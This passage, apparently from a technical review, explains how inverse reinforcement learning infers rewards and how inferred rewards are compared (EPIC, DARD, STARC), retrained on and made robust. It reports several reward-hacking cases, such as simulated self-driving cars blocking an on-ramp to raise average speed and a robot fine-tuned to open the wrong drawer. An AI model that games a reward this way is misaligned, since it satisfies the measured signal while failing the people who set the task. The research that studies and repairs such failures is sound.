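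To find out what the network had learned, Michaud and colleagues drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The output depended mainly on the "after" picture, so the network could not be following the environment's rule, which requires the "before" picture to locate the goal. They guessed that the network instead output 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was. In normal play the two rules give the same result, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

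They then tested the guess on pictures that never occur in normal play:

- With the goal removed altogether, the output was close to 1, although the true reward was 0.
- With goals in both corners and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0, although the true reward was 1.
- With many goals, and the agent on one, the output was a large negative number, although the true reward was again 1.

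The expert's moves contained no such scenes, so this is a coverage problem. More recordings of the same kind would not have fixed it.

The wrong rule still produced good behaviour in a new environment. In TwoGoals, both corners always contain a goal. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches a goal and 0 otherwise, while the learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Agents trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true one, probably because reaching a goal still gave the highest reward. For example, if the learned reward were 0 at a goal and −0.1 elsewhere, adding 0.1 and multiplying by 10 would give the true reward.

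Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment in which the learned reward would fail. If touching some object removed every goal block, the agent would go to that object, see no goals and collect the learned reward, but its true return would be 0. They did not run this test, but the predicted result follows from the rule the network had learned.

The same study found a more familiar shortcut in two Atari games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. The score changes in the same frame as the reward, so the network only has to detect a change in those pixels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the score changes one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward depended mostly on the ball.

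Removing the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but had a smaller effect on the agents than the noise might suggest:

| Game | Score display | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360 | 142 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 259 | 90 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

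In Seaquest, agents trained on the learned reward did relatively better without the feature it relied on. Even with the score on screen, where the learned reward's predictions were most accurate, they did far worse than agents trained on the true reward. A learned reward's accuracy on recorded play is evidently a poor predictor of how well an agent trained on it will do.

Saliency maps can show that a reward depends on the wrong thing, but not whether the mistake will affect behaviour, because they don't distinguish changes in the output that affect the best policy from those that don't. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 greatly changes the output but leaves the best policy the same. A slight change that swaps the best and second-best states can alter the policy completely.

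### Noisy and conflicting demonstrations

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology varied the quality of the demonstrations. Perdikis (2023), in *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, added noise to simulated demonstrations on a 5 × 5 grid and inferred the reward by a maximum entropy method. Each test used 200 demonstrations, and Perdikis repeated it 100 times. Perdikis compared the reward inferred from noisy demonstrations with the one inferred from perfect demonstrations, the best the method could do, rather than with the true reward. The measure of deviation averages the percentage differences across the squares.

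| Kind of noise | Largest deviation | Did the trained agent reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A random action at some steps | About 120% | 2 failures in 100 with 70% random steps, 17 with 80%, none below that |
| The same distorted choices in every demonstration | About 35% | Some failures even at the lowest level, 5% |
| A share of very bad demonstrations | Just over 60% | Always, even when 80% were bad |

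The inferred reward changed most under random actions, which did little harm, and least under repeated distortions, which did the most harm. This is probably because a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise tolerates any errors that leave every action possible and the best ones most common, as Skalse and Abate proved. If a square has one best action, a demonstrator who takes 70% of steps at random still chooses it 47.5% of the time and each of the other three actions 17.5%. Repeated distortions instead reset the probabilities of randomly chosen actions to 25%, so a wrong action can become exactly as common as the best one in every demonstration. Perdikis's method differs slightly from the one in the theorem, but the results are consistent with it.

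In *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Koev (2024) applied adversarial IRL to a mix of demonstrations from agents with different rewards. In this method, one network learns to act, and a second learns to tell the first network's moves from the demonstrator's and provides the inferred reward. Koev scored the trained agents on each environment's standard reward but did not measure the distance between rewards.

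In Lunar Lander, some demonstrators approached the landing pad from the left and others from the right. An agent trained on an even mixture scored 274, compared with 264 for an agent trained on consistent demonstrations. Agents trained on uneven mixtures scored between 180 and 225. Koev trained each agent only once, so chance may explain much of the difference. In a second version of the game, where the demonstrators favoured different engines, agents trained on mixtures scored 169 to 192, compared with 177 for consistent demonstrations.

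The failure was clearer in a treasure-gathering task, where the agent earns 1 for bringing home gold and 1 for bringing home a gem, but each demonstrator had learned to collect only one of them. Agents trained on consistent demonstrations averaged 1.8, while those trained on mixtures scored 1.0 at best, and none of them collected both treasures. The reward inferred from an even mixture was positive for the gold and negative for the gem, although half the demonstrators had deliberately collected the gem. An agent trained on this reward brings home a treasure every time, so a test that checked only whether it returned with a treasure would not detect the error in the reward.

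Koev also included malicious demonstrators, trained on the true reward with its sign reversed. The learner still worked when they supplied 10% of the demonstrations but failed in all three environments when they supplied 25% or more. Perdikis's learner succeeded with 80% bad demonstrations, but those were clumsy attempts at the right goal, not consistent pursuit of the opposite one. The two theses also used different algorithms.

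Labbé (2023), in *Conflicting demonstrations in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that severe conflict between demonstrations made maximum entropy IRL much worse at recovering rewards. Goals that were easy to learn could displace harder ones. It made no apparent difference whether the conflicting demonstrations came from two agents or from one with changing goals. *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* describes a related problem with traffic data, where learning from both calm and aggressive drivers produces an arbitrary average reward that misrepresents both groups.

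### Why subtraction misleads

Perdikis's table shows that the raw difference between two rewards can be a bad predictor of behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Rescaling a reward can make the difference enormous without changing how the reward ranks policies. Also, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for reaching a goal are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders. Cosine similarity, which Zhu and colleagues used, is unaffected by scale but can change under potential shaping, so some of the shortfall from 1 in their result may be harmless.

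Training an agent on the inferred reward and watching its behaviour can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent may fail because training went badly, even though the reward was right, or succeed even though the reward was wrong. Suppose a user prefers destination A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that still ranks A first and puts C above B. The agent will go to A, as the user wants, until A is closed, and will then go to C, the user's last choice.

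### How EPIC compares two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that can be computed without training a policy. It removes potential shaping and scale from both rewards, then compares what is left.

A small example is a shuttle that runs between a depot and a station. The true reward is 1 for each trip from the depot to the station and 0 for anything else, and γ = 0.9. One candidate reward doubles the true reward and adds potential shaping with Φ = 10 at the station and 0 at the depot. A second candidate gives 1 for staying at the depot and 0 for anything else. The first candidate makes the shuttle go back and forth, which is the right behaviour, while the second keeps it parked at the depot.

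| Move | True | Doubled and shaped | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Depot to station | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Station to depot | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Stay at the station | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Subtracting each candidate reward from the true reward ranks the two candidates in the wrong order. The absolute differences add up to 21 for the harmless candidate and only 2 for the one that makes the shuttle park.

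To remove shaping, EPIC replaces each reward with a canonical version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × average(s′) − average(s) − γ × overall average

Here average(s) is the mean reward for leaving state s with a randomly drawn action and next state. For the true reward, it is 0.5 at the depot and 0 at the station, and the overall average is 0.25. The reward for the trip from depot to station therefore becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.275. The formula works because raising Φ(s) by some amount lowers every reward for leaving s by that amount. average(s) falls by the same amount, so subtracting it cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels in the same way.

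| Move | True, canonical | Doubled and shaped, canonical | Parked, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | −0.275 | −0.55 | 0.725 |
| Depot to station | 0.275 | 0.55 | −0.725 |
| Station to depot | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Stay at the station | −0.225 | −0.45 | −0.225 |

The shaping has gone, and the harmless candidate is now exactly twice the true reward. EPIC removes the remaining factor by computing the Pearson correlation ρ between the canonical rewards, which ignores scale. It converts ρ into a distance between 0 and 1:

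EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The harmless candidate has ρ = 1 and a distance of 0, while the candidate that parks the shuttle has ρ = −0.55 and a distance of 0.88.

The calculation is even shorter when the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches. The canonical step then subtracts the same constant everywhere, so the EPIC distance can be computed from the correlation between the original rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. Suppose the true rewards for the three destinations are 2, 1 and 0, and the inferred ones are 2, 0 and 1. Then the correlation ρ is 0.5 and the EPIC distance is also 0.5, even though the agent behaved perfectly while the favourite destination was open.

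The distance depends on the coverage distribution, which is how often the researcher samples each state and move. If 98% of the samples come from the favourite destination and 1% from each of the others, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.32. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering every realistic move, and they found EPIC less sensitive to this choice than the alternatives they tried.

They also proved that a small distance limits regret, even in an environment with different dynamics. The regret of the inferred reward's best policy is at most

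16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often the best policies make some move than the coverage distribution samples it. On a 5 × 5 grid with four actions and uniform sampling, K can be as high as 2,500. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee multiplies the distance by 400,000 times the size of the reward, so it is useful only for extremely small distances. In practice, EPIC did better than this worst case and predicted the performance of trained agents.

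### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC draws the states before and after a move independently, so most of the moves it samples may be impossible. On a 5 × 5 grid where moves never fail, there are 25 × 4 = 100 possible combinations of state, action and next state. Uniform sampling draws from 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 combinations, 96% of which are impossible. A reward written by hand still gives sensible values for impossible moves, but a neural network may output anything because it never trained on them.

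*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) addressed this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). DARD removes shaping much as EPIC does but averages only over next states that the environment can produce, so the researcher needs to know the dynamics. It also lacks a guarantee about regret.

Skalse and colleagues supplied guarantees with a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). These remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scale, because two rewards put all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only in these ways. One version of the method works as follows:

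1. Choose any policy π and compute V(s), its expected return from each state, separately under each reward.
2. Replace the reward for each state and action with the average of R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s) over the next states S′ that the action may lead to. This is the action's advantage over following π.
3. Divide each list of advantages by its length, unless all its entries are zero.
4. Measure the distance between the two lists.

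A STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. When the distance is small, switching to a policy that does better under the inferred reward cannot lose much true reward, and when it is large, some such switch must lose a lot. EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies and gives no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues explain that no distance could give a lower bound for every environment, because where the next state is random regardless of the agent's actions, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance separately for each environment. In experiments by Skalse and colleagues, STARC distances could track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC or DARD.

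The disadvantage is that a small STARC distance in one environment can't be used to predict the distance in another. With uniform sampling, the EPIC distance between the A–B–G corridor's true and shaped rewards is 0.84 when the learner has stored the shaping by action. A STARC distance based on a random policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0 in the original corridor and 0.79 after the actions at A are swapped. STARC correctly shows that the error is harmless in the original corridor, while EPIC reveals the error before the actions are swapped. Which measure is better depends on whether the researcher knows which environment the agent will act in.

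### From simulated demonstrators to people

These experiments show that the gap between inferred and true rewards is real, but they can measure it only when someone has written down the true reward, which isn't possible for people. Michaud and colleagues observe that EPIC alone gives little insight into real-world accuracy, because researchers learn rewards when they can't specify the true one.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes for the true reward. A benchmark's creators could train a stand-in reward on a very large set of human data and compare other learned rewards with it. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.1 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.2 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.3 of the true one. But when the true reward is a person's, nobody can check that the stand-in is within 0.1 of it. They also suggest comparing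 rewards learned by different methods or from different data and trusting the largest cluster. Agreement is some evidence that a reward is right, but methods that share a wrong behavioural model could all learn the same wrong reward.

The simulated demonstrators are also simpler than people. Perdikis warns that artificial noise may not capture how human experts behave, and that a more complex environment could reveal further problems. Human errors are often systematic, like the repeated distortions that did the most harm on that 5 × 5 grid. *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior* simulated demonstrators with biases about time and found that every bias affected the inferred reward considerably, some more than others. To predict how much the inferred reward would differ from a particular person's true reward, a researcher would need to know which biases that person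 has and how strong they are.

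## Tests that train new agents on an inferred reward

In a retraining test, the researcher freezes the inferred reward, trains a new agent on it from scratch, and scores that agent by the true reward or, if the true reward is unknown, by task success. The test requires only a way to score what an agent does, so researchers can use it without the written copy of the true reward that measures such as EPIC require.

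### Why the first agent's success proves little

Many methods train an agent and its reward together. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a loop of this kind for nine video games:

1. The agent plays for a while and tries to maximise the current inferred reward.
2. An annotator compares pairs of clips from its play, each under two seconds long.
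3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the loop returns to step 1.

If the first agent finds a behaviour that the reward model overrates, clips of it can appear in the next batch, and the annotator's answers correct the model. A new agent trains on the final reward, which is no longer corrected. The new agent also starts out clumsy, and the final reward may give poor guidance about behaviour that the first agent abandoned long ago. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), describes this as a common problem in IRL. They reduced it by training the reward on moves from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

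McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that if a reward cannot train a new agent, the method that produced it has learned at most a policy. A policy may be enough for someone who needs only the first agent, but not for someone who later wants to use a better algorithm or a different kind of agent. Ibarz and colleagues had already retrained agents on frozen rewards but, as McKinney and colleagues note, gave the test only half a page and did not study what makes failures more likely.

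### More training for the first agent, worse results for the next

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test in HalfCheetah, a simulation of a two-legged runner. The true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large control signals. A program compared pairs of 50-step segments and chose between them using the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. Each reward-learning run used 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds.

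The researchers varied only how long the first agent trained, up to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward. More training raised the first agent's true return but lowered that of the new agents. Choosing rewards by the first agent's score would therefore have selected the worst ones.

The likely reason is that the larger training budget produced too few comparisons that included poor running. With a budget of 1 million steps, the first agent trained for 20,000 steps between batches of about 40 comparisons. With 8 million, it trained for 160,000 steps between batches, so it ran well after fewer batches, and most of the remaining comparisons were between two segments of good running. In the example data sets that McKinney and colleagues plotted, segments from the larger budget mostly had high true rewards, while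 those from the smaller one covered the range better. The researchers suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a new agent that could barely move. A more direct test of this hypothesis would fix the training budget and change only the mix of segments.

### False rewards in an unvisited room

The second environment is a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favours staying in the "inside" room. The first agent usually stays there, so the comparisons contain little information about the other room.

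When a single neural network supplied the reward, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The first agents scored about the same in both cases, so the failures could not be predicted from their scores.

For this test, the researchers computed the new agent's policy directly from the learned reward, without trial and error, so the failures came from the reward itself. In HalfCheetah, by contrast, a new agent might also have failed because the reward was hard to learn from.

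The single networks gave some squares in the unvisited room falsely high rewards. One such square is enough to attract an agent if its reward is higher than any in the inside room. Averaging the outputs of several networks makes this less likely. Suppose the highest reward in the inside room is 10, and a network's outputs for 200 unvisited squares vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The largest output will be about 13.7 on average, so the agent leaves. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 2.2 and the expected maximum to 6.1, so the agent stays. If all five networks made the same error, averaging would not help.

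On a simpler 10 × 10 grid, however, training the first agent for longer did not noticeably hurt the new agents, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true one began to grow after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards are simple, and that remedies such as averaging may not work on a larger scale.

### Why the failures do not contradict the proofs

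These failures seem to conflict with the proofs that most reward ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, since the new agents acted in that environment. The simulated judge followed exactly the model that the learner assumed, so a wrong behavioural model cannot explain much of the failure. Nor can indistinguishable rewards, because the invariance theorems show that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments would have determined the reward almost completely. The remaining explanations are coverage and limited data.

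The proofs that the ambiguity is harmless cover only rewards that fit all the data the learner could ever collect. The 2,000 comparisons in HalfCheetah contain at most 200,000 steps, and most of these steps are similar when the first agent had trained for a long time. A reward can fit those steps but be badly wrong elsewhere, and an agent that maximises it may reach states where the reward is wrong.

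Proofs about learning from demonstrations make similar assumptions. Villin and colleagues point out that earlier results on combining environments assume the expert's policy is known and require good coverage of the states. A real set of demonstrations may not meet either condition.

The theorems also describe the best policy for a reward without showing whether an agent could find it by trial and error. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent must reach the centre of a flat area. Maximum entropy IRL inferred a reward from four demonstrations, but that reward was high only near the demonstrated paths, so an agent that started elsewhere got no useful signal about which way to go.

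Their own method lets the agent improve for a few steps on the current reward, compares its actions with the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward so that the next improvement brings the two closer. Because the agent explores as it learns, the reward also has to guide it in situations the demonstrations don't cover. On two robotic control tasks, the method succeeded more than twice as often as other methods in the hardest tests with new starting points and goals.

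*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a result that also fits the coverage explanation. The researchers froze a reward model straight after pretraining and trained agents on it. In five of seven tasks, including HalfCheetah, these agents matched the best available comparison, an "oracle", on the true objective. In the continuous-control tasks, pretraining consisted of random exploration, which resembles the clumsy behaviour of a new agent. However, the method differs from McKinney and colleagues' in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

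### Tying the reward to states

Better coverage cannot rule out potential shaping in the inferred reward when all the demonstrations come from a single environment. If the shaping reward is assigned to actions, it can mislead an agent once the dynamics change, as in the swapped corridor. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL, which Koev later used, to prevent this.

The network that judges the agent's moves, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that a move came from the demonstrator:

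D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the agent's own probability of taking the action, and f is a learned function. The agent trains to fool the discriminator. Once the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator, the optimal discriminator outputs D = ½ everywhere. Then exp(f) = π(a | s), so f is the demonstrator's advantage for each action. An advantage is a poor reward to reuse in a changed environment, because it depends on where each action led in the original one.

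Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb any shaping. The reward is g, which depends only on the state, so it cannot give a bonus for an action.

The proof is short when moves never fail. Suppose two state rewards differ by φ(s) and produce the same noisy behaviour. Then φ must be a shaping term, so φ(s) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every state s′ that can follow s. Since φ(s) does not depend on the action, Φ must be the same at every state that can follow s. In the corridor, A and B can both follow A, and A and G can both follow B. Φ is therefore equal at A, B and G, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

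This result needs several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The demonstrator is noisy in the way the model assumes, since a perfect one leaves many state rewards possible.
- Chains of states that can follow a common state link every state to every other.
- Training finds the exact solution, which in general requires unlimited data.

A chessboard shows why the links between states matter. If the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step, it alternates between white and black squares. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, adding 10 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 9 from every black one does not change the agent's optimal behaviour. But if a new environment let the agent stand still, it could collect the extra 10 at every step by staying on a white square.

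Fu and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy computed from it was optimal after the dynamics changed. A version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than random behaviour. In a maze whose wall had moved, only agents trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently.

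The hardest test used a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new way of moving.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on the state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on an earlier adversarial method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Old policy from GAIL, an imitation method | −58.8 |

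The ant trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl forwards on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% as high as an ant trained on the true reward.

Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. In the original HalfCheetah environment, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could not. One possible reason is that the true reward includes a penalty for large control signals, which a reward based only on states cannot express directly.

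### Retraining on the voyages of real ships

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) trained new agents on rewards learned from human behaviour. They inferred the rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, represented on a map divided into hexagons about 7 km wide. Nobody knows the true reward behind these voyages, so the researchers measured how often the new agents reached their destinations on held-out routes.

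| Frozen training signal | New agents that reached the destination |
|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | 81% |
| GAIL's discriminator | 62% |
| Adversarial IRL without the split into g and h | 59% |
| The same, with adjustments for each ship | 59% |
| Linear reward from maximum causal entropy IRL | 17.5% |
| None (random moves) | 9% |

The agent trained alongside the ship-specific reward reached its destination only 4% of the time, but new agents trained on the same reward did so 59% of the time. Whether the first agent succeeds or fails is therefore not a reliable guide to how well the reward trains new agents.

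New agents trained on the linear reward reached the destination in up to 38.5% of episodes early in training, but this fell to 17.5% as they learned to loiter in high-reward areas. When the researchers computed routes directly from each reward, those from the linear reward followed the real shipping lanes most closely, while those from the nonlinear rewards were 12 to 14 times too long. A reward can evidently produce realistic routes and still train agents poorly, or the reverse.

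The state-only reward's lead agrees with Fu and colleagues' theory, but the new agents sailed on the same map, so the experiment did not test changed dynamics. GAIL's result is more surprising, because Fu and colleagues consider its discriminator unsuitable as a reward, since a fully trained one outputs ½ everywhere. Stopping training before that point can leave a usable signal, though perhaps only in familiar conditions. When Villin and colleagues trained GAIL in one of their very unequal environments and tested it on new dynamics, its worst regret was about four times that of a reward inferred by ordinary IRL.

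### Repairing a handwritten reward

Another way to deal with poor coverage is to start with a reward that already has sensible values in most situations. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned correction to a reward written by a person. One such reward, for high average speed, leads self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp so that other cars cannot join. The method compares the trained agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy and changes the reward to fit judgements of which is better. It mostly lowers rewards that were too high and leaves alone those that already give the right ranking.

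The researchers then trained new agents on the repaired rewards, using three random seeds in each of three simulations: motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment. All three rewards produced nearly optimal policies. When agents trained for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

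Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but an algorithm that learns faster may still find the flaw within that limit. Without the true reward, it would also be hard to notice when performance began to fall.

The handwritten reward probably explains part of the method's success. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network in a small grid task, the repair no longer produced a nearly optimal policy. All the preferences came from simulated judges, so these tests do not include errors in the model of human judgement.

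### When higher task success hides a new failure

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that task success can rise while an agent learns to do something wrong. They fine-tuned an existing robot policy instead of training one from scratch, but they kept the learned reward frozen and measured the results independently. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of the robot against a written instruction.

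Before fine-tuning, the robot succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer without completing the task 14.1% of the time. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used for fine-tuning | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, because most failures made little progress and scored low. But it barely distinguished opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one. If training is penalised for moving too far from the initial policy, the best new policy follows

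new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / c)

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose this doubles the weight of both successes and wrong-drawer failures relative to all other outcomes. Successes then rise from 17% to 26%, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 21%. Both replace low-scoring attempts in which the robot achieved little.

This calculation needs only the initial policy's attempts, so researchers can check a reward before training on it. In a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%.

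One correction to the Robometer reward re-renders the images of each attempt with every object the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, so the robot gets no reward for moving the wrong object. The correction also helped on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training on the original reward, but only to 11% after training with the corrected images.

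## Methods that act well without settling on one reward

Luo and colleagues could correct the images because they knew which mistake to look for. A researcher who doesn't know where an inferred reward is wrong can instead keep every reward the data support and look for behaviour that performs acceptably under all of them.

### A probability for every reward

Bayesian IRL starts with a prior, which gives each possible reward function a probability before the learner has seen any demonstrations. Each recorded action then raises or lowers those probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method because demonstrations rarely single out one reward. The updated probabilities form the posterior:

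P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₁ | s₁) × π_R(a₂ | s₂) × …

P(R) is the prior probability of the reward R, D is the list of recorded states and actions, and π_R is the Boltzmann policy for R. A reward gains probability if it makes the recorded actions likely.

Suppose the puddle on the three-by-three grid has a penalty of 1, 5 or 50, each equally likely at first. After a demonstrator with β = 1 goes up from the bottom-middle square ten times in a row, the posterior is 6% for a penalty of 1, 46% for 5 and 48% for 50.

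A posterior is wide when very different rewards keep substantial probabilities, as 5 and 50 do here. Missing coverage and reward ambiguity both keep it wide. A wrong behavioural model is more dangerous because it may not widen the posterior at all. For example, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can become almost certain of a wrong reward.

The prior makes explicit a preference among rewards that was less explicit in earlier methods. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's linear program, given a perfect demonstrator's complete policy, returns the most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero. They suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, and a prior that favours mostly low rewards with a few high ones when the task has a goal.

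Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and slightly suboptimal demonstrators. The average of the posterior was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's answer, and the resulting policy lost less true return. But the method has to draw many candidate rewards from the posterior, and checking each one requires the optimal values for that reward. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, saves work by adjusting the previous candidate's best policy instead of starting again. The amount of computation is still a concern, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes another sampler.

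### What the average hides

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the policy optimal for the average reward under the posterior has the lowest expected regret. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the average reward. An agent that follows this rule therefore still acts on a single reward, and it behaves the same whether the posterior around that average is wide or narrow.

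The barrier on the small grid shows the danger. The agent starts in the bottom-middle square and can wade through the puddles or take the longer dry route. Suppose the posterior assigns 98% probability to a puddle penalty of 1 and 2% to a penalty of 20.

| Route | Return if the penalty is 1 | Return if the penalty is 20 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wade | 7.1 | −11.9 | 6.72 |
| Walk round | 6.56 | 6.56 | 6.56 |

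The average favours wading by 0.16. The agent gains 0.54 if the penalty is mild and loses 18.5 if it is severe.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user decide how much such a loss should matter. Their agent maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst few per cent of the posterior)

The second average is called the conditional value at risk. In the puddle example, the worst 5% of the posterior consists of the 2% with a severe penalty and another 3% with a mild one, so wading averages −0.5 there. The agent therefore wades only if λ is above about 0.98.

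Brown and colleagues tested this on a factory machine that ages through four stages. At each stage the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is usually cheap, but the small chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes in the two before it. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

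In a second test, a single demonstration crossed only white squares and never entered one corner of the grid. An agent starting in that corner had to decide whether to take a shortcut across red squares. The agent that maximised average return took it. An agent that measured its return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red when λ was low. But an agent that considered only its own worst-case return cut across one red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too. The effect of caution therefore depends on what the agent compares its return with.

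*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that, because of the comparison with the demonstrator, the agent also tends to imitate where the posterior over rewards is wide and can improve on the demonstrator where the posterior is narrow.

Brown and colleagues scored each policy on rewards drawn from the learner's own posterior. Their agents handled uncertainty about the reward better than two earlier methods, but the test could not show whether the posterior was right. Brown and colleagues also warn against too much caution, since an overly cautious self-driving car might never merge onto a busy motorway.

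### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward by hand also leaves gaps, usually about situations that did not come to mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the training environment, and nowhere else. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

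P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

Here φ is the list of feature totals that an agent trained on the written reward would collect in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Combining this likelihood with a prior gives a posterior over the true weights.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target and stay off the grass. The designer writes a reward of 10 for reaching the target, −1 for each grass square and 0 for dirt. The training environment contains no lava, and the designer never thinks of it.

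1. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ is 0, whatever reward the designer writes.
2. Changing the true weight of lava therefore changes nothing in the formula.
3. The posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. If −10, 0 and 10 were equally likely before, they still are.

The robot then meets a map where the direct route crosses one lava square and the detour crosses two grass squares.

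| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that plans with the average reward drives into the lava, as it would if it took the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward.

They tested this on random maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards, and measured how often the robot entered lava. A robot that inferred a posterior over reward functions did so much less often than one that followed the written reward. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one reporting grass and the other reporting the target. The robot following the written reward could treat lava as the target, while the one using the posterior went to the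 square that both sensors identified as the target.

A more realistic version had no lava feature. Each square instead had 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. The researchers fitted the written reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target squares. The cautious robot still avoided lava. All methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained on the three safe terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

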